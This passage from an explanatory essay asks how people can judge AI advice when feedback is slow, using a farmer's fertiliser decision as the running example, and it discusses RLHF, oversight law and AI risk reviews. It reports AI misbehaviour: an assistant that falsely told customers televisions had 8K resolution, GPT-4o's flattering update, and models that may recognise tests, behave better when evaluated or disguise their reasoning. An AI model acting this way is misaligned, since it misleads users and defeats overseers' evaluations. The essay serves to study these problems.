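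The two figures come from different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. Fregosi and colleagues also call a single answer miscalibrated if it is wrong but confident. But a well-calibrated adviser that is 90% sure should still be wrong one time in ten, and those answers would mislead people in the same way.

Participants rated confident advice as clearly more useful than hesitant advice, while calibration made only a small difference to their ratings. If farmers respond similarly, a company that uses their ratings to improve its chatbot could make it sound more confident without making it more accurate.

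People can learn to correct for an AI that overstates or understates its confidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people moving dots, then an AI's answer about which colour was most common and how confident it was. Participants judged whether the AI was right. The colours were equally common, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

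| The AI's stated confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 rounds | Correct judgements, last 10 of 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people had almost entirely corrected for confidence that was too high or too low. Reversed confidence was harder to correct for, and 44% of the people who saw it never learned to read it reliably.

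These participants learned whether they were right immediately after every judgement, and the typical session took nine minutes. A farmer would need 50 years to see 50 results about fertiliser. The AI's confidence was also an unusually clear signal, since someone who knew how it worked could have judged 97% of the AI's answers correctly. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or absent. The experiment shows that people can make the correction, but it gives no reason to expect farmers to learn to do so from harvests.

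The developer can make the correction instead, using past seasons, as researchers did for India's monsoon forecasts. If only 65% of a chatbot's 90%-confidence recommendations beat the usual dose in old trials, the chatbot should show 65%. It should also say what the figure refers to. "I'm 80% sure" could mean that the dose agrees with the manual, but the farmer wants to know how likely a 50 kg dose is to earn more than a 20 kg dose this season.

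### Explanations that a farmer can check

Chatbots usually give reasons, but Fok and Weld argue that reasons improve decisions only when they help a person verify the answer. In their main example, an AI says that a maze has a way out. A person would have to solve the maze to check this, but if the AI also draws the route, she can check it in seconds. The AI can then be useful even if it is usually wrong. Suppose someone is right 80% of the time alone and can always recognise the AI's correct answers. An AI that is right only 10% of the time would raise her accuracy to 82%, because it would solve a tenth of the problems and she would solve 80% of the rest.

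Most explanations in experiments list the factors that influenced the AI, which doesn't show whether its answer is right. Fok and Weld collected 29 comparisons from earlier studies. Explanations clearly helped people with an AI outperform both people alone and the AI alone in only five comparisons, the same five in which people could use the explanation to check the answer. The match is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the results were known.

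In May, the farmer can check some of the information behind a recommended dose, but no explanation can let her verify the dose itself, because the result depends partly on rain that hasn't fallen. The chatbot may have the wrong field boundary or last year's fertiliser price, or it may not know that she grew beans there last season. If she finds a mistake, she should ask again with the right information, although 50 kg may still turn out to be a good dose. If she finds none, the chatbot could still be wrong about how her maize responds to nitrogen, which she can't check.

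Fok and Weld also suggest a harder maze, where the task is to find the nearest of three exits. They predict that drawing one route would not help much, but drawing the shortest route to each exit would. For the same reason, a chatbot should show what it expects the farmer to earn from 0, 20 and 50 kg, in a wet year and a dry one. She could then see whether 50 kg earns the most only at a maize price she doesn't expect to get.

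### Pauses and counter-arguments

Another approach is to make people think harder when they are likely to trust an AI too much or too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) had people answer science questions and doctors diagnose written cases with help from a simulated AI. Participants rated their trust in it out of 10 after each of 30 problems. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

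The researchers then had the AI argue for its answer when trust was below 5, and give reasons its answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. At those moments, the supporting arguments improved accuracy by 10 to 19% and the counter-arguments by 8 to 20%. On the science questions, making people with high trust wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced over-reliance. Showing a message before the advice saying the AI was thinking had little effect on people with low trust.

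The same measures could backfire when the AI used them all the time. Constant supporting arguments made doctors less accurate. When the AI was overconfident, highly trusting people did worse with constant counter-arguments than with none. The groups were small, with 20 doctors or 30 other people in each. The supporting arguments also came with a 15-second wait, so the extra time may explain some of their benefit.

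This approach would be hard to copy on a farm. Participants learned the right answer after every problem, which Srinivasan and Thomason say is unrealistic in most settings, and the AI had information about how much they trusted it. The AI was also right 64 to 71% of the time. If an AI is usually wrong, low trust is justified, and arguing harder for its advice would do harm.

Pausing before acting on the advice is safer, and the farmer loses little by it because top dressing can usually wait a day or two. But she won't learn how her soil responds to nitrogen by thinking for ten more seconds. A pause helps most if she uses it to check a price, measure the field or ask someone who has tried a similar dose.

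### Withholding advice

A chatbot can also decline to answer when it has little evidence, which researchers call abstention. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time about soils on which it has good evidence and 55% of the time about others, while the farmer is right 65% of the time about both. If half her questions are about each kind of soil and she always follows the chatbot's advice, she will be right 67.5% of the time. If it answers only the questions about the first kind and she decides the rest herself, she will be right 72.5% of the time.

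Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) found in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* that people may respond differently to an adviser that sometimes gives no advice. They analysed eight personal finance decisions by each of 455 people, who never learned whether they or the AI had been right. These people were therefore closer to a farmer's position in May than most participants in these experiments were. The AI gave one group no advice on two of the middle four decisions and advised the other group on all eight.

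| Who received the advice | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves as most expert | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

*Share of the last two decisions on which people switched to the AI's recommendation.*

Abstention mainly seems to have stopped the self-rated experts from losing interest. Before the first missing answer, both groups of experts accepted advice at similar rates, and acceptance later fell only among those whose AI always advised. Experts whose AI abstained also found the tasks less tiring, but the researchers estimate that this explains only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. The fall among everyone else could be due to chance.

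The AI abstained at random, although participants had read that it would advise when its input was likely to help. Its abstentions therefore gave no information about its accuracy, yet the experts followed its advice more often afterwards. This did them no harm because all the advice was sound, but with a worse adviser the same effect would be over-reliance. A farm chatbot should abstain only for a real reason, such as having no trial data from similar soil, and should give that reason. When the chatbot abstains, a farmer with no extension agent within reach still has to choose a dose, so suggesting a small test would help.

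### Trust carried over from other advice

Good rain forecasts can make a farmer more willing to follow the same chatbot on fertiliser. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured this kind of carry-over between tasks in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. In their study, 240 people did ten rounds each of checking grammar, planning trips and answering questions about pictures, with the tasks in random order. They could answer themselves or leave it to a simulated AI, which was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures.

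People who rated the AI's accuracy 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task expected it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate at the start of the next. If the same held on a farm, a run of good forecasts that raised the farmer's estimate of the chatbot's forecasting accuracy from 50% to 90% would raise her starting estimate of its accuracy on fertiliser by about 12 to 17 points.

Some of this link may exist because some people are optimistic about every task. But in an analysis that left out people's stated beliefs, the AI's actual accuracy in one task also predicted what people expected in the next. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as a departure from rationality, which seems too strict. A company that makes good rain forecasts may be more competent in general, so it is reasonable to expect slightly better advice from it on other tasks.

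These participants saw the right answer after every round and could correct a mistaken first impression within minutes, although they changed their beliefs only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. A farmer, who sees results only once a season, could go on trusting the fertiliser advice too much for decades. Biswas and colleagues suggest showing people how reliable an AI is at each task. On a farm chatbot, the fertiliser screen might show that the recommended dose did better than local practice in 12 of 18 past seasons, and leave out the 20 correct rain forecasts.

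### A trial on part of the field

The most direct evidence comes from dividing a field and applying the chatbot's recommended dose to one part and the farmer's own dose to the other. Many farms can run this simple trial together.

In May, each farmer enters the dose she plans to use before she sees any advice. The chatbot then recommends a dose, and the app stores both figures with the date, the model version and the model's stated confidence. With this record, nobody has to rely on memory in August, and the company can't choose afterwards which recommendations to count. Researchers can also use it to see how much weight each farmer gives the advice when she decides what to do on the rest of her land.

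The farmer marks out two adjacent strips, and the app randomly assigns the chatbot's fertiliser dose to one of them, because if she chose, she might give the better soil to the dose she favours. She uses the same seed on both strips, weeds them on the same days and records how much fertiliser she actually applied. At harvest she leaves out the rows along the shared edge, where fertiliser may have washed across, and weighs each strip's crop separately. The trial should concentrate on farms where the two doses differ, since comparing nearly identical doses reveals little.

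The company or, preferably, an independent institute then combines the results. If adjacent plots have the yields assumed earlier and results vary independently from farm to farm, 300 farms would be enough to measure that season's average gain to within about 2 percentage points. One season's results would not show how well the dose works in other weather, so the trial should include districts with different rainfall and run for several years. Each farmer should get a table of her own results and the average for farms like hers, since seaweed farmers in Indonesia changed their methods only after seeing such a summary.

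In the trial, one strip gets the worse dose, and weighing two harvests takes time. If farmers with poor results stop reporting, the average will make the chatbot's advice look better than it is. The organisers should pay for every report, whatever the result, and compensate farmers for any maize they lose.

The first farmers to take part would still have to choose a dose for the rest of their land without these results, but their harvests could make the early evidence more reliable for those who join later. Researchers usually can't test surrogacy because they know the treatment for one group of people and the final outcome for another. Here they would have the dose, the June greenness and the harvest for the same strips. If strips that were equally green in June yielded differently depending on the dose, greenness alone would not be a safe guide. Researchers could also count how many of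 the recommendations that the chatbot made with 80% confidence beat the farmer's own dose. That too would take several seasons, because one drought could make most of the recommendations fail together.

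## AI oversight that relies on quick feedback

Even with 300 farms, a trial would need several years to show whether a chatbot's doses pay in different kinds of weather. Companies that train chatbots want feedback much sooner, so they often ask people to rate an answer they have just read. Other forms of oversight (the ways people check and correct AI systems) also assume that people soon find out whether an AI was right. A company may release a new model because a few thousand users liked it for a week. An official may approve an AI's recommendation years before its result is known. People who judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe must do so before one happens.

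### How a rating becomes advice

A common way to train a chatbot is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The AI writes two answers to the same question, and a human rater picks the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a second system, the reward model, to predict how much raters would like any answer. They then adjust the AI to produce high-scoring answers more often.

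Suppose the Busia farmer has bought 50 kg of urea and asks how to apply it during a dry week in May. Urea left on dry soil loses some of its nitrogen to the air, so she would do better to bury it.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Scatter it today | Bury it beside each plant, which takes two more days |
| Harvest it promises | Ten sacks | About seven, or five if July is dry |
| Raters who prefer it in May | 80% | 20% |
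| Average harvest in August | Six sacks | Seven sacks |

*Invented figures.*

Answer A promises more maize for less work, so most raters prefer it. Reward models usually turn such preferences into scores with the formula

share who prefer A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A share of 80% gives A a lead of ln 4, or about 1.39. Developers also limit how far training can move the AI from its earlier behaviour. In the standard version, fully successful training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(lead ÷ β), where a smaller β means a looser limit. If the AI used to give both answers equally often and β is 0.5, the odds become 16 to 1, so it now gives A about 94% of the time. This raises its average score but lowers the average harvest of farmers who follow it from 6.5 sacks to about 6.1.

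The raters in this example did their job honestly. An agronomist would probably have chosen B, so ratings can work well when the raters know enough to predict the result. But the training never uses the actual harvest, and more ratings of the same kind would only reinforce the reward model's higher score for A.

### Showing raters a simulated outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a way to show raters an outcome without waiting for it. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a simulated user acts on the AI's answer and a language model predicts what happens next. The rater sees the prediction before judging the answer. In the fertiliser example, the rater would see six sacks for answer A and seven for answer B.

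An ordinary rater has to guess how things will turn out, and the AI's answer can influence that guess. The AI can therefore get a better rating by making raters too hopeful. In the new method, developers can hide the AI's answer from the model that predicts the outcome, so a rosy description of a product doesn't improve the prediction.

The researchers trained small open models from Meta to act as shop assistants. The assistant could see a table describing three products, but the customer could not. Each customer required a certain feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. The customer scored −1 for buying a product without that feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. A larger language model played the customers and raters, providing 11,000 comparisons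 for each kind of task.

When one of these models, Llama 2, learned from immediate ratings, its satisfaction score reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but customers' average benefit fell to −0.71. In one example, an assistant trained this way told a customer that two of the televisions had 8K resolution when none did. When training used simulated outcomes instead, satisfaction was 0.41, but the average benefit was 0.18.

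Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of a newer model, Llama 3, on 200 people recruited online. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
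| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

*The regret rate reflects whether buyers chose to return the product. Results from Liang and colleagues.*

The two assistants' first ratings were almost the same, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the second assistant. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, people's initial satisfaction had no clear link to how well they had done.

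The training on shopping also affected other tasks. On a set of questions that tests whether a model makes things up, the original Llama 3 scored 0.41, the version trained on immediate ratings scored 0.38, and the version trained on simulated outcomes scored 0.52. However, the models were small and are now old, and the assistants in the study with people gave answers written in advance.

A shop is also much easier to simulate than a farm, because whether a television has 8K resolution can be looked up in a table, while a harvest depends on soil and future rain. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator helps, because its mistakes don't depend on what the AI tells the customer. When the assistant's own, weaker model predicted the outcomes, the average benefit was still 0.12.

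But a mistake in the simulator can still favour bad advice, even if the AI didn't cause it. If the simulator leaves out the nitrogen that urea loses on dry soil, it will predict seven sacks for both answers, and raters will again choose the one that sounds better. If it overestimates how much heavy doses add to the harvest, training will push the AI towards recommending them. And if a company uses the same crop model to recommend the dose and simulate the harvest, the advice would look right in the simulation even if it was wrong.

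Liang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, raters who see a long enough simulated future make nearly the same choices as someone who sees all the consequences. If the simulation stopped in June, raters would favor advice that produces green leaves, a surrogate outcome that can improve while profit falls. Before using this method for farm advice, a developer would have to check the simulator against real harvests from seasons it had not been trained on.

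### A chatbot that users liked too much

OpenAI ran into the problem of quick feedback in April 2025, when it released a ChatGPT update that made its GPT-4o model sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

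OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and helpful. The update added another, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

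The checks before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI ran an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on different people, and the small number of users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. A larger A/B test would have measured more precisely how much people liked the model, but it would not have shown whether the model's advice was good for them.

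OpenAI finished releasing an update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that it had made the model too flattering, and began restoring the old version on Monday. It could act quickly because flattery is visible in conversations. If the update had instead made fertiliser advice slightly worse, a weekend of monitoring would probably not have revealed the problem.

OpenAI changed several things at once, so it is impossible to tell from this episode how much harm the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did by themselves. The company also considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

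### The person who approves the decision

Another safeguard is to have a person review what an AI recommends. The European Union's AI Act requires this kind of human oversight for high-risk systems. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, the company that provides a system must enable the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. It must also enable them to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on the system automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

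These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These include AI used in credit assessment, hiring, education and law enforcement. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

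A chatbot that recommends fertiliser would probably not count as high-risk, but a system that scores a farmer's loan application could. Suppose a loan officer in a European bank reviews 100 recommendations from such a system, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. If she accepts every recommendation, she makes 80 good decisions. Now suppose that after training on automation bias, she becomes more sceptical and overrides 20 of them. If she can't tell which are wrong, she will on average correct four errors and reverse 16 good recommendations, leaving 68 good decisions.

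When a loan officer overrides the AI, she gains one good decision if the AI was wrong and loses one if it was right. To improve on the AI's decisions, she needs to be right in more than half of her overrides, although only a fifth of the recommendations are wrong. A warning about automation bias can prompt her to look more carefully, but it contains no information about which applicants will repay. In the experiment by Peters and Scharlau, a similar warning did little good.

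Awareness is most useful when the overseer has something to check. The students in the flight simulator could check their gauges. The loan officer can check the system's income and debt figures and catch errors that come from bad data. But she may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and she never learns whether the people she turned down would have repaid.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) ask whether the law should only require awareness of automation bias or regulate the risk directly. Besides warning the loan officer about the bias, the bank could record her decision before she sees the AI's, follow the loans for several years, and show her how her overrides turned out. It could also approve small loans for a few randomly chosen applicants near the approval cutoff to see whether they repay.

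For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, the Act goes further and requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. A second person helps because both can compare the images. Two loan officers would gain much less from conferring if neither could foresee a default.

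### Ten years without a failure

People may also come to trust an AI because nothing has gone wrong so far. How much this should reassure them depends on how many chances it has had to fail. If the probability of failure is *p* each time, and the occasions are independent, the probability of *n* occasions without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians often set this probability at 5%:

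highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a farmer follows a chatbot's advice for ten seasons and never loses a crop to it, the farmer can rule out only failure rates above about 26% per season at 95% confidence. If the advice ruined the crop in 26% of seasons, there would still be a 5% chance of ten good years in a row.

| Occasions without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
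|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 36 | 8% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

This doesn't mean the true rate is likely to be 26%. A farmer with other good reasons to trust the chatbot can believe it is much lower, but most of her confidence has to come from those reasons. Even advice that ruins a crop one year in 20 has about a 60% chance of ruining none in ten years.

Observing thirty farms for ten years would give 300 harvests, which would lower the limit to 1% if failures on different farms were independent. If the advice fails only in a severe drought, which hits all thirty farms together, farmers have had only ten chances to see it fail, and the limit is still 26%. The formula also assumes that people notice every failure. If farmers recognise only half of them because they blame the rain for the others, ten years with no recognised failure are compatible with a failure rate of 52%.

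AI companies can collect far more outcomes than a farmer can. After a million conversations without a failure, the formula gives an upper limit of about three in a million on the chance of failure per conversation, if the conversations are independent and someone would have noticed a failure. This is strong evidence about ordinary conversations, but much weaker evidence about failures that would occur only in a rare situation, such as when a model has access to the company's own computers and a reason to misuse it, because most of the million conversations did not involve that situation.

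### Judging a catastrophe before it happens

Some failures would be so harmful that overseers can't wait for the first one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk that its Claude models could cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. The company rates this risk as low. It argues that the models are unlikely to be very capable of doing harm covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder kinds. As evidence, it cites experience with earlier models, analysis of how it trained the current ones, and tests of their behaviour.

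METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also guess that the risk is low, but mainly because the models' capabilities are limited. They give less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR states that it removed nothing and changed none of its conclusions.

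None of this evidence comes from observing the outcome people fear. Similarly, a farmer who lets a chatbot choose the dose for two rows of maize can be confident that it won't ruin her, even if she has no idea whether its advice is good, because it controls so little of her crop. She can't have that confidence once it decides for the whole field. The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited also stops holding as models improve, and Anthropic lists the possibility of sudden changes in relevant capabilities among its report's limitations.

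In an earlier assessment, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from another model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low but not negligible. They said they would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Such a record proves little by itself. If each week counts as one chance to fail, a weekly failure rate as high as 53% is still plausible after four clean weeks. The reviewers also considered tests of what the model could do, Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions, and other evidence.

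METR was also wary of relying on the previous model's record. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 to make dangerous aims very unlikely. METR replied that the changes in training might be too large for the older model's good behaviour to offer strong assurance. The farmer faces the same question whenever her chatbot is updated, though METR could ask the developer what had changed.

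The review's main disagreement with Anthropic was about whether the model behaved normally during tests. Models can sometimes recognise that they are being evaluated, and might behave better as a result than they would in real use. Test behaviour, a kind of surrogate outcome, would then no longer predict what the model does later. METR rated itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad aims from the tests.

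In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. She wants companies and outside evaluators to publish much more of the evidence behind their conclusions so that other scientists can judge it. Publication makes it easier to see how much of a conclusion depends on judgement, though it can't supply missing outcomes.

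### Work that people can check at once

Some AI work can be checked without a long wait. A programmer can run code within seconds, and a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a formal mathematical proof, can confirm a result that no one has read. Developers can use such checks to train and test AI on many problems without asking people which answers they prefer.

Proof checkers and code tests still leave some things for people to validate. Someone has to make sure the statement in the proof checker means what mathematicians think it means. Code tests cover only the cases someone thought to include, and a security flaw may stay hidden for years. In a farm app, a test could immediately catch a mix-up between acres and hectares, which would change the dose by a factor of about 2.5. But the code could pass every test and still recommend a dose that loses money.

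Another approach, process supervision, rewards an AI for sound reasoning as well as, or instead of, a good result. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label individual steps as right or wrong in a model's solutions to competition maths problems. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on whether the final answers were correct, then used each to pick the best of many solutions to new problems. The reward model trained on step labels picked a correct solution to 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for the one trained on final answers.

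A rater could check a fertiliser recommendation in the same way, without waiting for August. Suppose the chatbot measures the field, estimates how much nitrogen the soil lacks, predicts how much maize each extra kilogram will add, and compares the value of that maize with the price of urea. The rater can verify the area, the price and the arithmetic. The prediction about maize matters most, but she can judge it only if someone has already tested it in similar fields.

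The reasoning that raters see must be the reasoning that produced the answer. A model could choose 50 kg because raters like confident, generous doses, then write a plausible calculation that gives 50 kg. Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 relied partly on limits to the model's ability to reason in ways that people can't follow. METR agreed with the overall claim but judged that the evidence on the model's ability to disguise its reasoning was limited.

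In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. In the quizzes by Jones and colleagues, by contrast, one persuasive AI argued unopposed. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without help.

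In that experiment, a program verified quotations from the story, so the judges could rely on them. In a debate about fertiliser, one AI could likewise point out that the other had used last year's price. But in May, neither AI can know July's rainfall, so the judge might side with the better speaker. If both AIs are copies of one model and rely on the same faulty soil map, both may miss the fault. Developers would need to show that the better-supported answer wins when both debaters are uncertain, and that it still wins when they are much more skilled than the judge.

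Process supervision and debate can both guide an AI before any outcome arrives. But Lightman and Khan needed maths problems and stories with known answers to tell that their methods worked. To show that either method improves fertiliser advice, someone would have to compare the advice it produces with real harvests, at least for a sample of farms and seasons. The developer could then use the method with some confidence on new questions that resembled those in the sample.

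### What carries over from farming

Any adviser takes a long time to judge when feedback is slow. A bank that learns once a year whether its AI was right about the economy would need decades to judge it, just as the farmer would. Combining results from a thousand banks that use the same model would not give a thousand separate tests.

However, developers have some advantages over farmers. They can save the exact advice, rerun an old version of a model, and ask it the same question a thousand times with one detail changed.

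Fertiliser doesn't behave differently because it is in a trial. If the soil and weather are alike, urea that feeds a test strip will feed the rest of the field in the same way. An AI may recognise a test and behave differently, so even a large, well-run trial with random assignment might not show what it would do elsewhere.

The farmer can also test doubtful advice on a small scale. She can try a dose on two rows, risk only a few kilograms of maize and know more by August. Overseers can do the same with many decisions by giving an AI small loans to assess or minor repairs to plan before larger ones. They can't test for a catastrophe this way, because a small version of the task may not give the AI the abilities or the opportunity that make the large one dangerous.

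It is less clear how well the findings about farmers' behaviour apply to professional overseers. Farmers in Karnataka answered fewer calls after a false alarm, partly because their own crops were at stake. A loan officer risks the bank's money, has colleagues and written records to consult, and may have to use the AI even if she doesn't trust it. She might learn more from late outcomes than a farmer does, or she might change jobs before they arrive.
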